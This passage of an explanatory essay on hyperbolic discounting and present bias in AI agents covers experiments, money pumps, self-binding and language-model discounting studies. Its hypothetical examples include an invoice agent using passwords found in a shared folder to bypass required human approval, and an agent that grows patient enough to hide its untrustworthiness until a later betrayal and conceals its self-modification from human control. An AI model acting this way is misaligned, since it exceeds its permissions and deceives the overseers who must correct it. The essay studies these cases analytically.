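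The same ambiguity affects an experiment by Moghimi and colleagues. A simulated investor could buy one goal halfway through a 30-period run and another, twice as valuable but more expensive, at the end. The investor bought the early goal in 43.8% of runs with hyperbolic discounting at k = 0.05, against 27.5% with exponential discounting at γ = 0.99. The researchers call this a preference reversal, but their investor was resolute and never departed from its first plan. At the start of a run, the hyperbolic investor valued the late goal 1.4 times as much as the early one. An investor that applied the same weights afresh at the halfway point would value it only 1.14 times as much, so it would probably have bought the early goal even more often.

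Developers who want the best performance have little reason to build an agent that reverses its preferences. Fedus and colleagues tested their hyperbolic agent on 19 Atari video games, and it outperformed a strong exponential agent on 14. But a third agent, which learned the many estimates and then acted on a single exponential one, did about as well. The gain therefore seems to have come from learning about several time scales, not from acting hyperbolically.

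Moghimi and colleagues compared their time-varying agent with the fixed-weight design on 50 Atari games. The time-varying agent scored higher in 39, with a mean improvement of 39.9%. When they also gave the fixed-weight agent the time, the lead shrank to 33 games and 15.7%, so much of the original gain probably came from having that information. They ran each agent only three times per game, for a fifth of the usual training length. Still, the time-varying agent, which kept to its first plan, did better in both comparisons. Their methods don't yet extend to policy-gradient training, which adjusts behaviour directly and is the usual choice for language models.

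### Not knowing how long the future will last

An agent may discount a reward because it might not survive to collect it. In this case, according to Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, the right discount function depends on what the agent knows about the risk. If the hazard rate (the risk of losing the reward per unit of time) is a known constant λ, the chance of surviving for t days is e^(−λt), so the agent should discount exponentially. If λ is unknown, the agent has to average the survival curves for all the values it considers possible. When its beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the average is hyperbolic:

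∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) · e^(−λt) dλ = 1 / (1 + kt).

The discount curve flattens because a high risk would probably have stopped the agent early. If the agent is still running after a long time, the risk is probably low, so waiting one more day reduces the expected reward only slightly.

Fedus and colleagues built the Pathworld environment to test this idea. The agent chooses one of several paths, where path i takes i² steps and pays i at the end. Each run has a hidden risk of dying at every step. With k = 0.05, path i is worth i / (1 + 0.05i²) on average, so the 16-step and 25-step paths tie for best at 2.22. The hyperbolic agent estimated these values almost exactly. An exponential agent with γ = 0.975 also chose the best path, but it misjudged the others. For instance, it would value a 100-step path paying 10 at 0.80 instead of 1.67. Hyperbolic discounting was a sensible response to the unknown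 risk, but the agent chose only once per run, so it could not reverse its choice.

Whether an agent like this ever reverses depends on whether it learns from having survived. Suppose k = 0.25 per day. After s days of survival, an agent that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability has k = 0.25 / (1 + 0.25s). An agent that ignores its survival uses k = 0.25 for every choice.

| Day | The choice | Agent that updates | Agent that starts afresh |
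|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 now or 100 on day 10 | Values the 100 at 28.6, takes the 50 | Values the 100 at 28.6, takes the 50 |
| 0 | Plan for 50 on day 30 or 100 on day 40 | Plans to wait | Plans to wait |
| 30 | 50 now or 100 on day 40 | Values the 100 at 77.3, waits | Values the 100 at 28.6, takes the 50 |

The updating agent never reverses its preference. On day 0 it gives the reward on day 40 about 77% of the weight of the reward on day 30, and it still does on day 30. Surviving to a certain day raises the chance of reaching every later date by the same factor, so the ranking of later rewards stays the same. Lattimore and Hutter proved that time consistency requires an agent's later weights to be its first weights multiplied by one constant, and the updating agent meets this condition.

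The updating agent becomes more patient over time about rewards at a given delay. It takes an immediate 50 on day 0, but on day 30 it waits for the 100. This is the opposite of a sudden defection after long cooperation. In simulations by Schultheis and colleagues, a saver likewise spends its income at first and invests it later, once its estimate of the risk has fallen.

For this reason, Dasgupta and Maskin argue in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* that Sozou's theory can't explain why people break their plans. They distinguish two meanings of hyperbolic discounting, one corresponding to failing a front-end delay test and the other to breaking a plan. Sozou's model explains only the first. Dasgupta and Maskin add that a person who has survived should become even more determined to wait, but in the calculation above the ranking stays the same.

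### Starting every session with the same beliefs

A language model in ordinary use may resemble the agent that starts afresh. This is an inference, not a tested result.

A model often starts each session with the same instructions and no record of earlier sessions. Its network doesn't change between sessions either. The model would therefore start each session with the same expectations from training about how long such arrangements last, however many sessions had already gone well.

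In the repeated game from the earlier sections, this could produce a sudden defection. Suppose an agent doesn't discount the future for its own sake, but doesn't know how long the arrangement will last. It thinks the arrangement is equally likely to be a short trial, with a 50% chance of another round each time, or a lasting one, with a 95% chance. If it defects, it loses 2 points in every later round, for an average total of 2 points in a trial and 38 in a lasting arrangement. Its expected loss is therefore 20 points, so in round 1 it refuses to defect for any smaller gain.

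A trial would almost certainly have ended by round 11, so an agent that remembers the first ten rounds is 99.8% sure that the arrangement is lasting and refuses any gain below 37.9. If asked in round 1 about a gain of 30 in round 11, the agent says it would refuse, because reaching round 11 would show that the arrangement was lasting. But if it plays round 11 in a new session with its original beliefs, its threshold is back at 20 and it takes the 30.

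Real deployments often give the model some of the missing information. An invoice agent that reads a log of three thousand approved invoices can work out that the arrangement has lasted. The argument also holds only if the model cares about what happens after the session ends. As Fedus and colleagues note, the hazard may also depend on the agent's own behaviour. If the agent knows that the company will keep it for as long as it follows the rules, it has no unknown risk to average over. An experimenter could test the explanation by showing a model its own record, which should make it more patient.

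### Rewards that sometimes arrive early

Dasgupta and Maskin offer another explanation, in which the agent is unsure when a reward will arrive. They imagine a blackbird waiting for fruit to ripen. It can watch only one bush at a time, and crows may eat the fruit first.

Suppose, for illustration, that the crows come at a rate of 5% a day. The raspberries are worth 100 and should ripen on day 10, while the blackberries are worth 125 and should ripen on day 20. As judged on day 0, either fruit also has a 4% chance of ripening on each day before its expected date. On day 0, the bird values the raspberries at 67.9 and the blackberries at 72.4, so it watches the blackberries. If nothing has ripened by day 5, the two are about equal. On day 10, the raspberries are worth 100 and the blackberries 90.9, so the bird has switched to the raspberries. Each day without ripe fruit removes part of the chance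 of an early reward, and the bird loses more from this at the blackberry bush because its fruit is worth more.

The bird gains by switching, and it could have planned the switch on day 0, so its preferences are time-consistent. But Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that evolution gives animals urges that suit typical situations. Such an urge may also make an animal switch when the dates are fixed and switching is a mistake. By analogy, an agent trained on tasks whose results sometimes come early might learn to drop a long wait when a quicker result is close, and then do the same on a task where the dates are fixed.

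This would require training tasks with the right pattern of early rewards. If only the nearer reward could come early, the bird would have no such reason to switch, because the nearer prospect would instead lose value as the days passed. An agent that could see whether the dates were fixed might also learn to treat the two situations differently.

### Blending patient and impatient people

A language model learns from text by many writers, and a blend of their preferences can be time-inconsistent even if each writer is consistent. Suppose half of the writers discount exponentially with a monthly factor of 0.5 and the other half with a monthly factor of 0.95.

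| Months of delay | Impatient writers' weight | Patient writers' weight | Average weight | Fall in the average over the next month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 27.5% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.725 | 20.5% |
| 6 | 0.016 | 0.735 | 0.375 | 5.9% |
| 12 | 0.0002 | 0.540 | 0.270 | 5.0% |

The impatient writers give distant rewards almost no weight, so the average weight on those rewards comes almost entirely from the patient writers. Each group alone would always make the same choice between 100 points and 120 points a month later, but a system that used the average weights would not. If the 100 were available now, it would take the 100, since it would value the 120 at 87. If both rewards were a year further away, it would value the 100 at 27.0 and the 120 at 30.8, and plan to wait for the 120.

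The mathematics is the same as for uncertain survival, with different people in place of different possible risks. Dasgupta and Maskin note that Martin Weitzman obtained the same result in 2001 and used it to argue that governments should apply declining discount rates to public investments. Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved more generally in *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015) that when people with different discount rates share one stream of benefits, any method of combining their preferences is time-inconsistent if it respects unanimous agreement and doesn't let one person decide.

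A group can't avoid time-inconsistent choice by updating as the lone survivor does. The survivor learns that the high risks were probably not real, but the group's impatient members are still there a year later. To keep to its original plan, the group would have to cut their weight in its decisions from a half to less than 0.05%.

Language models probably don't average preferences in this way, though. A model trained to predict text may imitate one kind of writer or the other, depending on the context. If it picked one at random for each answer, it would take the 100 half the time at every distance. It would plan to wait and then take the 100 in a quarter of cases, and do the reverse in another quarter. These changes of mind would look like noise, whereas present bias pushes choices in one direction, as it did in the snack experiment.

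Averaging could enter later, when developers turn people's judgements into a reward. If raters score each answer and the developer averages the scores, the result can behave like the average in the table. If raters only pick the better of two answers, half of them prefer the 100 at every distance from the reward. In a choice like this, blending therefore produces a reversal only if training averages how strongly people prefer things rather than counting their choices.

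### Copying people who give in

A model could also copy present bias from people who have it. People write about their resolutions and about breaking them, and a model that predicts both kinds of text well must capture the difference. A perfect imitator of the people in the snack experiment would choose fruit about half the time when asked a week ahead and 17% of the time when the snacks arrived, and it would not need a discount function of its own to do so.

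Systems that infer what people want from their behaviour can mistake present bias for a lasting preference. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) represents people as naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters. In one example, a naive walker fails to foresee that she will want to stop at a donut store once she is close to it. A system that assumed she was time-consistent would conclude that she had wanted a donut all along. If it acted on that conclusion, it would send her to the donut store however far away she was, so it would have a mistaken goal but no present bias.

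Human writing is also a biased record of human choices. Much of it recommends patience, and a model that absorbed the advice might be more patient than the people who gave it. Further training to act as a helpful assistant may also weaken the model's imitation of people. Any human bias that remained would depend on whom the model was imitating. It might choose the immediate reward when the text resembled a diary and wait for the larger one when it resembled an accountant's report, like the cue-following policy described in the previous section. Measuring language models' choices is a better guide to how much bias they absorbed than reasoning about their training data.

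### What reinforcement learning rewards

Reinforcement learning with one discount factor discourages an agent from reversing its plans within an episode. Skalse and Abate define three kinds of agent, all of which behave optimally under exponential discounting. An agent that has fully learned to maximise exponentially discounted reward therefore carries out its original plan, whether or not it foresees its later choices.

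Suppose an episode offers a shortcut that gives 50 points at step 10 and ends the task, or a full solution that gives 100 at step 20. With γ = 0.99, these are worth 45.2 and 81.8 at the first step. A policy that starts on the full solution but then takes the shortcut collects 45.2, which is 36.6 less than a policy that continues. The training algorithm makes the higher-return behaviour more likely, and the switch to the shortcut gradually disappears.

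Language models often receive a single reward at the end of the episode. The coding models in the opening section, for instance, earned their reward for a finished submission. Group Relative Policy Optimization, a widely used method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, scores several complete answers to the same question and credits every part of an answer equally, without discounting. The leading developers publish few details of their current methods, so it is unclear how representative these examples are. A single undiscounted reward also favours consistency, because at every step, 100 points at the end are worth twice as much as 50.

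Developers who want faster agents might also subtract a fixed amount of reward for each step. If the penalty is one point, an agent that waits ten more steps loses 10 points whether the wait starts now or later. The penalty makes the agent hurry equally when it plans and when it acts, so it doesn't cause reversals either.

This pressure works only on choices that come up in training. Fedus and colleagues point out that if a task has no real conflict between a nearer and a larger reward, every discount function leads to the same best behaviour. Even tasks with such a conflict may not distinguish two agents. For example, the hyperbolic agent with k = 0.02 never reverses its preference between 50 points and 100 points ten days later, so it earns the same reward as an exponential agent with δ = 0.99. The two agents would differ only on a choice such as 100 points or 115 points ten days later,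 where the hyperbolic agent does reverse. Training without such choices would never correct the reversal.

An agent's response to rare temptations is hard to correct because training includes few examples of them. If a tempting shortcut appears in one episode in 10,000 and training lasts 50,000 episodes, the agent encounters it about five times. The agent might still learn to resist it from similar but more common situations, if it treats them alike.

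### Why a model's preferences may differ from its training rule

Developers often choose a discount factor, such as γ = 0.99, because it works well in training, so it need not reflect how patient anyone wants the agent to be. Moghimi and colleagues explain that discounting makes learning more stable by reducing the influence of distant rewards, which are hard to estimate. The algorithm doesn't check why the network chose its actions, so any preferences that lead to the same actions in training receive the same reward.

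Successive rounds of training may also use different discount factors. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) analyses agents that discount exponentially at every moment, but with a factor that changes over time. Suppose a model was first trained with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, and later training changed this to 0.9. The first version would value 100 points ten steps away at 90.4, and wait for them instead of taking 50 now. The second would value them at 34.9, and take the 50. The company would see the model abandon its plan, but the cause would be the change in discount factor between versions.

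Ordinary training may leave the most room for present bias between sessions. Within an episode, the algorithm directly rewards the agent for giving later steps their proper weight, but it ignores everything after the episode. If the agent cares only about the current session, it makes no plans for later sessions that it could break. But it might learn to care a little about later sessions, perhaps from human writing that treats the future as important.

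Suppose an agent gives full weight to rewards in the current session and a weight of 0.4 to rewards in all later ones. In session 1, it considers a choice between 50 points in session 10 and 100 points in session 11. It values them at 20 and 40, so it plans to wait for the 100. In session 10, it values them at 50 and 40, so it takes the 50. This is quasi-hyperbolic discounting with β = 0.4 and a session as the unit of time, and it could arise even if every training episode rewarded consistent behaviour. It is an open question whether any current model discounts this way. Developers could discourage it by training agents on tasks that span several sessions and rewarding the total, so that taking the 50 would earn less than waiting.

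## Whether a capable agent would remove its own inconsistency

Present bias in AI systems could turn out to be a passing problem. An agent that keeps breaking its plans loses something each time, and an agent clever enough to see this might put a stop to it. The argument has four steps:

1. Time-inconsistent preferences leave an agent worse off by its own standards.
2. A capable agent notices the loss.
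3. It can bind its later self or change its own preferences.
4. Time inconsistency therefore disappears as agents become more capable.

The claim about the agent's own standards needs some care, because a time-inconsistent agent has different standards on different days. When the agent with k = 0.25 drops its plan to wait for 100 points and takes the 50, its choice is a mistake by its earlier standard but correct by its later one.

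### A trader who profits from the reversal

The money pump avoids this difficulty. It is a series of trades that leaves the agent worse off by every standard it ever had, even though the agent accepts each trade willingly.

Suppose the agent holds a claim to 50 points on day 30. On day 0, a trader offers to replace it with a claim to 100 points on day 40, for a fee of 2 points. The agent values the original claim at 5.9 and the new one at 9.1, so it accepts. On day 30, the trader offers 50 points immediately if the agent gives up the later claim and another 20 points. The agent values the claim at 28.6 and the trade at 30, so it accepts again. It ends up with the 50 points it would have received anyway, minus the 22 points it gave the trader.

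In *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?*, Callender (2022) traces the reputation of exponential discounting as the rational form to the argument that any other curve produces preference reversals, which someone could in principle exploit, and economists treat being exploitable as a grave failing. Callender is not convinced, and argues in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting* (Callender, 2018) that non-exponential discounting is often rational.

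The pump is also slower than the best-known money pump, which exploits circular preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a man who prefers computer A to B, B to C and C to A, and pays a dollar for each swap. After three swaps he has his original computer back and is three dollars poorer, and the trader can start again. The hyperbolic agent's ranking of any pair of claims switches only once, so the trader needs a new pair for every round.

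A sophisticated agent, which foresees its later choices, refuses the first trade. It knows on day 0 that it would pay 20 points on day 30 to swap back. Accepting would therefore leave it with 30 points on day 30, worth 3.5 now, for a fee of 2, while keeping the original claim is worth 5.9. The agent avoids the money pump, but its preferences are still just as inconsistent. The encyclopedia describes money pumps that work even on agents with foresight, but those exploit circular preferences, and a hyperbolic agent's preferences on any one day are not circular.

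Competition between traders can protect even a naive agent. Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, show that in a competitive market no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what they can consume, although a monopolist could exploit the same consumer. In the example, traders who discount by 1% a day would value the claim to 100 points at about 90 on day 30, so the agent could sell it for close to that and end up well ahead. According to the 2004 version by Yariv and Laibson, once trading has costs, such exploitation is plausible only if people misjudge their own future behaviour.

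An AI agent that works for one company has no competing buyers for its finished tasks, but the company is unlikely to exploit its inconsistency with a money pump. The money pump argument shows that inconsistency can cause losses, but not that an agent will often incur them.

### Foresight has a cost too

The sophisticated agent avoids the pump but still does not get the 100 points it originally wanted. In other situations, foresight makes things worse. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) studies agents that must complete a series of steps to reach a reward. As in the gym example, a sophisticated agent never starts a course it will later abandon, but it sometimes collects only an exponentially small fraction of the best possible reward.

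Suppose an agent with β = 0.5 and δ = 1 can collect a single reward on any day. The reward is worth 10 points on day 1 and grows by half each day until it reaches 384 on day 10. On day 9 the agent would take the 256 points available, because it values 384 a day later at only 192. A sophisticated agent knows this on day 8, so it compares 171 points now with half of 256, and takes the 171. The same reasoning applies on every earlier day, so it takes the 10 points on day 1. A naive agent, which wrongly expects to hold out until day 10, waits until day 9 and gets 256.

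On day 1, the sophisticated agent values the 384 points at 192. It would give up to 182 points for a lock that made it wait. An agent with perfect foresight can therefore lose a lot through inconsistency, and it has the strongest reason to bind itself.

### Whether the agent would notice

This kind of foresight requires more than general ability. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent can use the sophisticated strategy only if it knows exactly how its discount weights will change at every later step. A language model could explain hyperbolic discounting well and still be poor at predicting what it would do if it later found a password.

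A capable agent might also have few chances to discover its inconsistency. Game-playing programs commonly search a fixed number of moves ahead, which is a time-inconsistent way to plan. Lattimore and Hutter remark that this seems to cause serious trouble only rarely in practice, presumably because most strategic games don't have rewards that penalize it. A program could therefore become extremely strong without ever suffering a loss that would reveal its inconsistency.

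### An agent that distrusts its future self

In *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) consider how the argument applies when the agent does notice its inconsistency. They warn theorists against assuming that a rational artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad abilities comparable to a person's, would be time-consistent. In economics, an agent is rational if its preferences are complete and contain no cycles and it acts on them. This definition doesn't require an agent to agree with its later self, just as it doesn't require two people to agree with each other.

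Their example uses the discount weights 1 / (1 + t), with t in days. On Monday, the agent learns that on Tuesday it can choose between a reward of 16 that day and a reward of 30 on Wednesday. On Monday these are worth 8 and 10 to the agent, so it prefers to wait. On Tuesday they are worth 16 and 15, so it takes the 16.

Miller and Yampolskiy think an AGI whose preferences emerged unpredictably from its training or design would almost certainly be time-inconsistent, because most ways of discounting are. Their argument is weakened by the fact that training does not produce discount functions at random, and that reinforcement learning with a single discount factor favours consistency within an episode.

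The agent in the example can't assume its later self will carry out its plans, a problem Miller and Yampolskiy compare to dealing with another agent. An AGI would normally protect its goals from change, since it would do less to achieve its present goals if they were altered. But it might accept a change that made others treat it better, such as acquiring a dislike of giving in to blackmail. If its future selves are in effect other agents, it might also change its preferences to improve how they behave.

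The alteration they propose is to replace 1 / (1 + t) with

1 / (1 + t + m),

where m is the time since the agent changed itself. On Tuesday m is 1, so the 16 is worth 16/2 = 8 and the 30 is worth 30/3 = 10. The agent waits, as it wanted to on Monday.

They also give reasons why an AGI might leave its preferences alone. Its creators may have prevented it from changing them, or it may dislike changing itself. It might want to hide its ability to change itself until it is free of human control. After a very rapid rise in capability, it might not want to spend even a few nanoseconds fixing the inconsistency while there were resources to capture.

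The agent could also constrain its later self by making it less intelligent or giving it worse information. The later self would know that the earlier one had been better placed to decide, and might defer to it. Miller and Yampolskiy concede that this is dangerous, because the weakened agent may make poor decisions, and that it works badly when the earlier self can't foresee the situations the later one will face. An agent that became consistent this way would also become less capable, so consistency and capability need not increase together.

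### What a hyperbolic agent turns into

The repair changes more than the broken plan. Suppose a hyperbolic agent fixes its weights on day 0, so that from then on a reward due on day s always has the weight 1 / (1 + ks). On day m, an immediate reward has the weight 1 / (1 + km), and a reward t days later has 1 / (1 + km + kt). Dividing the second weight by the first gives

(1 + km) / (1 + km + kt) = 1 / (1 + k′t), where k′ = k / (1 + km).

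On every later day, the agent therefore chooses like a hyperbolic discounter with a smaller k. The longer ago it bound itself, the more patient it is. The previous section's agent, which learned from having survived, followed the same formula, but it grew more patient because it gained evidence about the risk, not because it was holding to a decision as this agent is.

For an agent that starts with k = 0.25, the figures are as follows.

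| Days since it bound itself | k′ | Value of 100 points due in ten days | Value of 1,000 points due in a hundred days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 28.6 | 38 |
| 30 | 0.029 | 77.3 | 254 |
| 365 | 0.0027 | 97.4 | 787 |
| 3,650 | 0.00027 | 99.7 | 973 |

Once the agent binds itself, its discount weights are fixed to dates, so it becomes more patient over time without changing its plans. On the day it binds itself, it is as impulsive as ever. If it would have used the password on the Friday of the invoice backlog, binding itself that day wouldn't stop it. In the repeated game with a 95% chance of another round, a loss of 2 points per round and k = 1, the agent takes any gain above 4.3 points in the round when it binds itself. Ten rounds later it takes only gains above 17.9, and after a hundred rounds only gains above about 32. The threshold approaches 38, which is the threshold of an agent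 that doesn't discount at all.

This growth in patience depends on the shape of the curve. If the quasi-hyperbolic agent with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9 binds itself, the weight on today is 1 and the weights on all later days contain the same factor β. From the next round on, β cancels out of every comparison, so the agent becomes an ordinary exponential discounter. Its threshold rises from 9 to 18 in that round and stays there.

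*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) reports simulations of both kinds of agent. At every step, the agent could take 4 points or continue along a six-step route to 1,000. At one setting, a hyperbolic agent that measured delays from the present took the 4 points at all 200 steps, each time planning to start the long route at the next step. Another agent gave each date t a fixed weight, which fell as t^(−1.01). It took the 4 points for about 100 steps, then alternated between the two options, and finally followed the long route every time. It collected 15,412 points, compared with 792 for always taking the 4 points and 33,000 for always following the long route.

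The second result, which looks like growing patience, is hard to reconcile with the formula. With those weights, 1,000 points seven steps away should be worth about 140 at the first step, while taking 4 points at every step until then should be worth only about 10 in total, so the agent should have followed the long route from the start. Its early impatience may have come from its approximate planning search, so the algebra supports growing patience better than the simulation does.

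Self-repair could thus turn an impulsive agent into a very patient one, which isn't always an improvement. Suppose the 1,000 points are the proceeds of a betrayal that will become possible in a hundred days, if nobody has caught the agent misbehaving before then. On the day it binds itself, the agent would misbehave for an immediate gain of 40 points, which would spoil that chance and show its supervisors early that it couldn't be trusted. A year later, facing a similar prospect, it would refuse anything below 787, so it would no longer commit the lapses that might have exposed it.

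### Language models as they are now

The argument fits present language models poorly, mainly because they have little control over how they will change. Only the developers can retrain a model, and the new version may discount differently, whatever the old one had decided. A model can become much better at mathematics or programming without gaining any power over its own preferences, so greater capability alone doesn't ensure that it can remove an inconsistency it notices.

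An agent often has no single later self to bind, either. A company may run fifty copies of the invoice agent at once, each in its own session with no memory of the others.

Miller and Yampolskiy worry that an AGI travelling near the speed of light, or close to a black hole, would lack the absolute measure of elapsed time that their repair requires. A language model agent has a similar problem if it starts each session with no record of earlier ones, because it doesn't know m, the time since it bound itself. If it treats every session as the first, m is always 0 and it returns to its original preferences.

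A memory file, which an agent writes in one session and reads in later ones, could supply the date. It might also serve as a commitment. On Tuesday, the invoice agent could write that it must not use passwords it finds in shared folders, however large the backlog. On Friday, with β = 0.4, clearing 400 invoices is worth 400 to it and the future work it would lose is worth 380. The agent would refuse if it counted going against the note as a loss of more than 20 invoices. If the backlog were 600 invoices, the agent would still have planned on Tuesday not to use the passwords, but on Friday it would have to count going against the note as a loss of more than 220 invoices to refuse.

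Developers train language models to follow written instructions, so a note to itself might influence a model more than a resolution influences a person. This is conjecture, and the invoice agent's behavior is a reason to doubt it. That agent broke an existing rule that a human must approve every payment, so a note repeating the rule would help only if the agent gave its own earlier words more weight than its employer's. A later instance could also delete the note or decide that it didn't cover the case, and a naive agent would see no need to write one.

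A restriction outside the agent's control would be more reliable. On Tuesday, the agent could ask the company to remove its access to the shared folder, much as some people in the work experiments wanted a device to hold them to their first allocation. The agent would need enough foresight to ask, and the company would have to agree, but the agent would not need to be able to change its own weights.

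Developers have good reason not to make agents better at binding their later choices. An agent with that ability could lock in a bad plan as firmly as a good one, and people would then find it harder to correct. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that creators who believed they had given an AGI the right goals might deliberately stop it from changing those goals. This safeguard would also preserve any inconsistency the AGI already had.

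## Choices between sooner and later rewards by language models

Most of the evidence on how current language models choose between sooner and later rewards comes from questions about money, in which a researcher offers a model a smaller sum soon or a larger one later and varies the sums and dates. The answers are fair evidence of how patient models are, but much weaker evidence of whether a model's preference reverses as the smaller sum gets closer, which would be time-inconsistent.

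The early studies mainly asked whether models choose as people do. Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 considered the amounts when both rewards came at the same time, but chose the earlier reward when the dates differed. An agent like this has no discount rate to measure, because no later sum is large enough to make it wait. They also estimated lower discount rates when they asked in languages that mark the future weakly in their grammar. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, compared models with people under several styles of prompt. Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) report in *EconEvals* that Ross, Kim and Lo first checked that a model's choices were orderly enough to interpret, which matters for the later studies too.

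### A hyperbola fitted to GPT-4o

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 in 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum at which the model was equally likely to choose either option. A model evenly split between $1,000 now and $1,250 in a year, for example, would give a reward a year away a weight of 1,000/1,250 = 0.8. The weights for all the delays make up the model's discount curve.

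A hyperbola fitted the discount curve of OpenAI's GPT-4o closely, and an exponential fitted it poorly. As scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose across models, the hyperbola fitted better and the exponential worse. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the distant future, because hyperbolic weights fall slowly at long delays. They left out models whose answers did not produce a consistent curve, so the trend describes only the remaining models.

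If more capable models really discount hyperbolically, we should expect them to reverse some of their preferences, but a model that works out a fair return using simple interest will look like a hyperbolic discounter even if it has no special preference for immediate money. A sum that earns simple interest at a rate k per month grows from 1 to 1 + kn over n months. A chooser who wants that return therefore gives a reward n months away a weight of 1 / (1 + kn), which is the hyperbolic formula. At 1% a month, $1,000 grows to $1,600 in five years with simple interest and to $1,817 with compound interest. Enke and colleagues found that rough arithmetic has a similar effect on people's choices.

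A language model that uses simple interest as a shortcut for compound interest may reverse its preferences, depending on how it applies the shortcut. Suppose it discounts at 1% a month and must choose between $1,000 and $1,110 a year later. If the $1,000 is available now, the model takes it, because $1,000 would grow to $1,120 in a year. Now suppose both payments are two years further away. If the model calculates interest only over the year between the payments, it still takes the $1,000. If it discounts each payment back to today, the $1,000 is worth about $806 and the $1,110 about $816, so it switches to the $1,110.

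- If the model discounts each sum back to the present, it values the $1,000 at 1,000/1.24 = $806 and the $1,110 at 1,110/1.36 = $816. It plans to wait, and will change its mind later.
- If it applies simple interest only to the year between the payments, it still wants $1,120, so it still chooses the $1,000. It never reverses.

The two methods give identical answers whenever the smaller sum is available now. Mazeika and colleagues always offered the $1,000 now, so their data can't show which method, if either, GPT-4o used.

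### Implied interest rates at four delays

Fish and colleagues used smaller steps between the sums. They told a model that it was choosing for a user between $100 "right now" and a larger sum in one month, six months, a year or five years, and asked it to explain its reasoning. For the one-month wait, the later sum rose from $100.10 to $105 in steps of ten cents. They asked each question 20 times, reversing the order of the options half the time, and calculated the yearly interest rate that best matched the answers. The 16 models, released between May 2024 and November 2025, had overall rates from 3.8% (GPT-5 mini) to 11.4% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet).

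An exponential discounter would show the same rate at every delay, while a hyperbolic discounter's rate would fall steadily as the delay grew. Fish and colleagues also report the rates for each delay, and the table gives these rates for six of the models, along with the average of all sixteen.

| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% |
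| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.6% | 6.9% | 5.7% | 9.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| o4-mini | 3.1% | 4.1% | 3.7% | 4.7% |
| Average of all 16 models | 8.8% | 6.1% | 5.9% | 6.6% |

For 14 of the 16 models, the discount rate was lower for a year's wait than for a month's, as expected under hyperbolic discounting. But for 12 of them it was higher for five years than for one year, which is inconsistent with a hyperbola. Only Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rate fell with each increase in delay. GPT-5's rate hardly changed with the delay, so its choices were close to exponential discounting.

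GPT-4o was tested in both studies, so its two results can be compared. If the rates are continuously compounded, a hyperbola matching its 12.7% for one month would predict 12.4% for six months, 12.0% for a year and 9.9% for five years. The actual rates from six months onwards were about half as high. A constant rate of 5.1% a year plus a one-off premium of 0.6% for accepting any wait comes much closer. This model is fitted to the one-month and six-month rates, and it predicts 5.8% for one year and 5.3% for five, compared with actual rates of 5.7% and 6.0%.

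The different instructions may explain why the same model's discounting looked hyperbolic in one study and not in the other. Mazeika and colleagues told models to answer with a single letter, while Fish and colleagues asked them to think the decision through. If writing out the reasoning removes most of the hyperbolic shape, that shape probably came from quick, rough valuation. The effect of the instructions is still a guess, because the studies also used different sums and only Fish and colleagues had the model choose for a user. A researcher could easily test it by running one set of questions with both instructions.

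### How large a present bias the rates allow

When the smaller sum is always available now, quasi-hyperbolic discounting predicts a one-off premium for any wait. On this interpretation, GPT-4o has a β of about 0.994. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the least patient model in the study, has a β of about 0.988 and otherwise discounts at about 10% a year.

This would be a very mild bias. Gemini 3 Pro Preview would wait a month instead of taking $100 immediately only if the later payment were at least $102.09, but $100.83 would be enough if both payments were still far away. Its preference would reverse only for later sums between those two figures. The invoice agent in the earlier example had a β of 0.4 and stood to lose 950 invoices' worth of future work. With a β of 0.988, it would break its plan only if misusing the password cleared between about 939 and 950 invoices, which would rarely happen. A model's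 β for a user's money may not carry over to its own tasks, but the money data show no sign of a strong present bias.

Even the mild bias may not be real, because Fish and colleagues suggest that the high one-month rates could reflect the trouble of switching to a delayed payment. In one of 20 trials, Gemini 3 Pro Preview took $100 now over $105 in a month. Its stated reasons were that the user might need the money, that the payer might default, and that for most users an extra $5 wouldn't be worth the effort of keeping track of the payment. A fixed inconvenience of this kind raises the discount rate a lot over one month and very little over five years.

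Round numbers could also explain the high one-month rates. Four of the models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o) had one-month rates between 12.1% and 12.7%, which correspond to later sums between $101.01 and $101.06. All four therefore seem to have started waiting as soon as the gain passed one dollar. A model that followed such a rule would show a high one-month rate, but would make the same choice if both payments were a year further away.

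### A questionnaire for people and a test with deadlines

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave models a questionnaire of 27 choices between a small immediate reward and a larger delayed one, which psychologists use to estimate people's discount rates. The models' discount rates (k) were below 0.005 per day, three to eight times lower than the 0.013 of a human comparison group. A person with k = 0.013 would want $139 in thirty days in place of $100 now, while the models' rates imply between $105 and $113.

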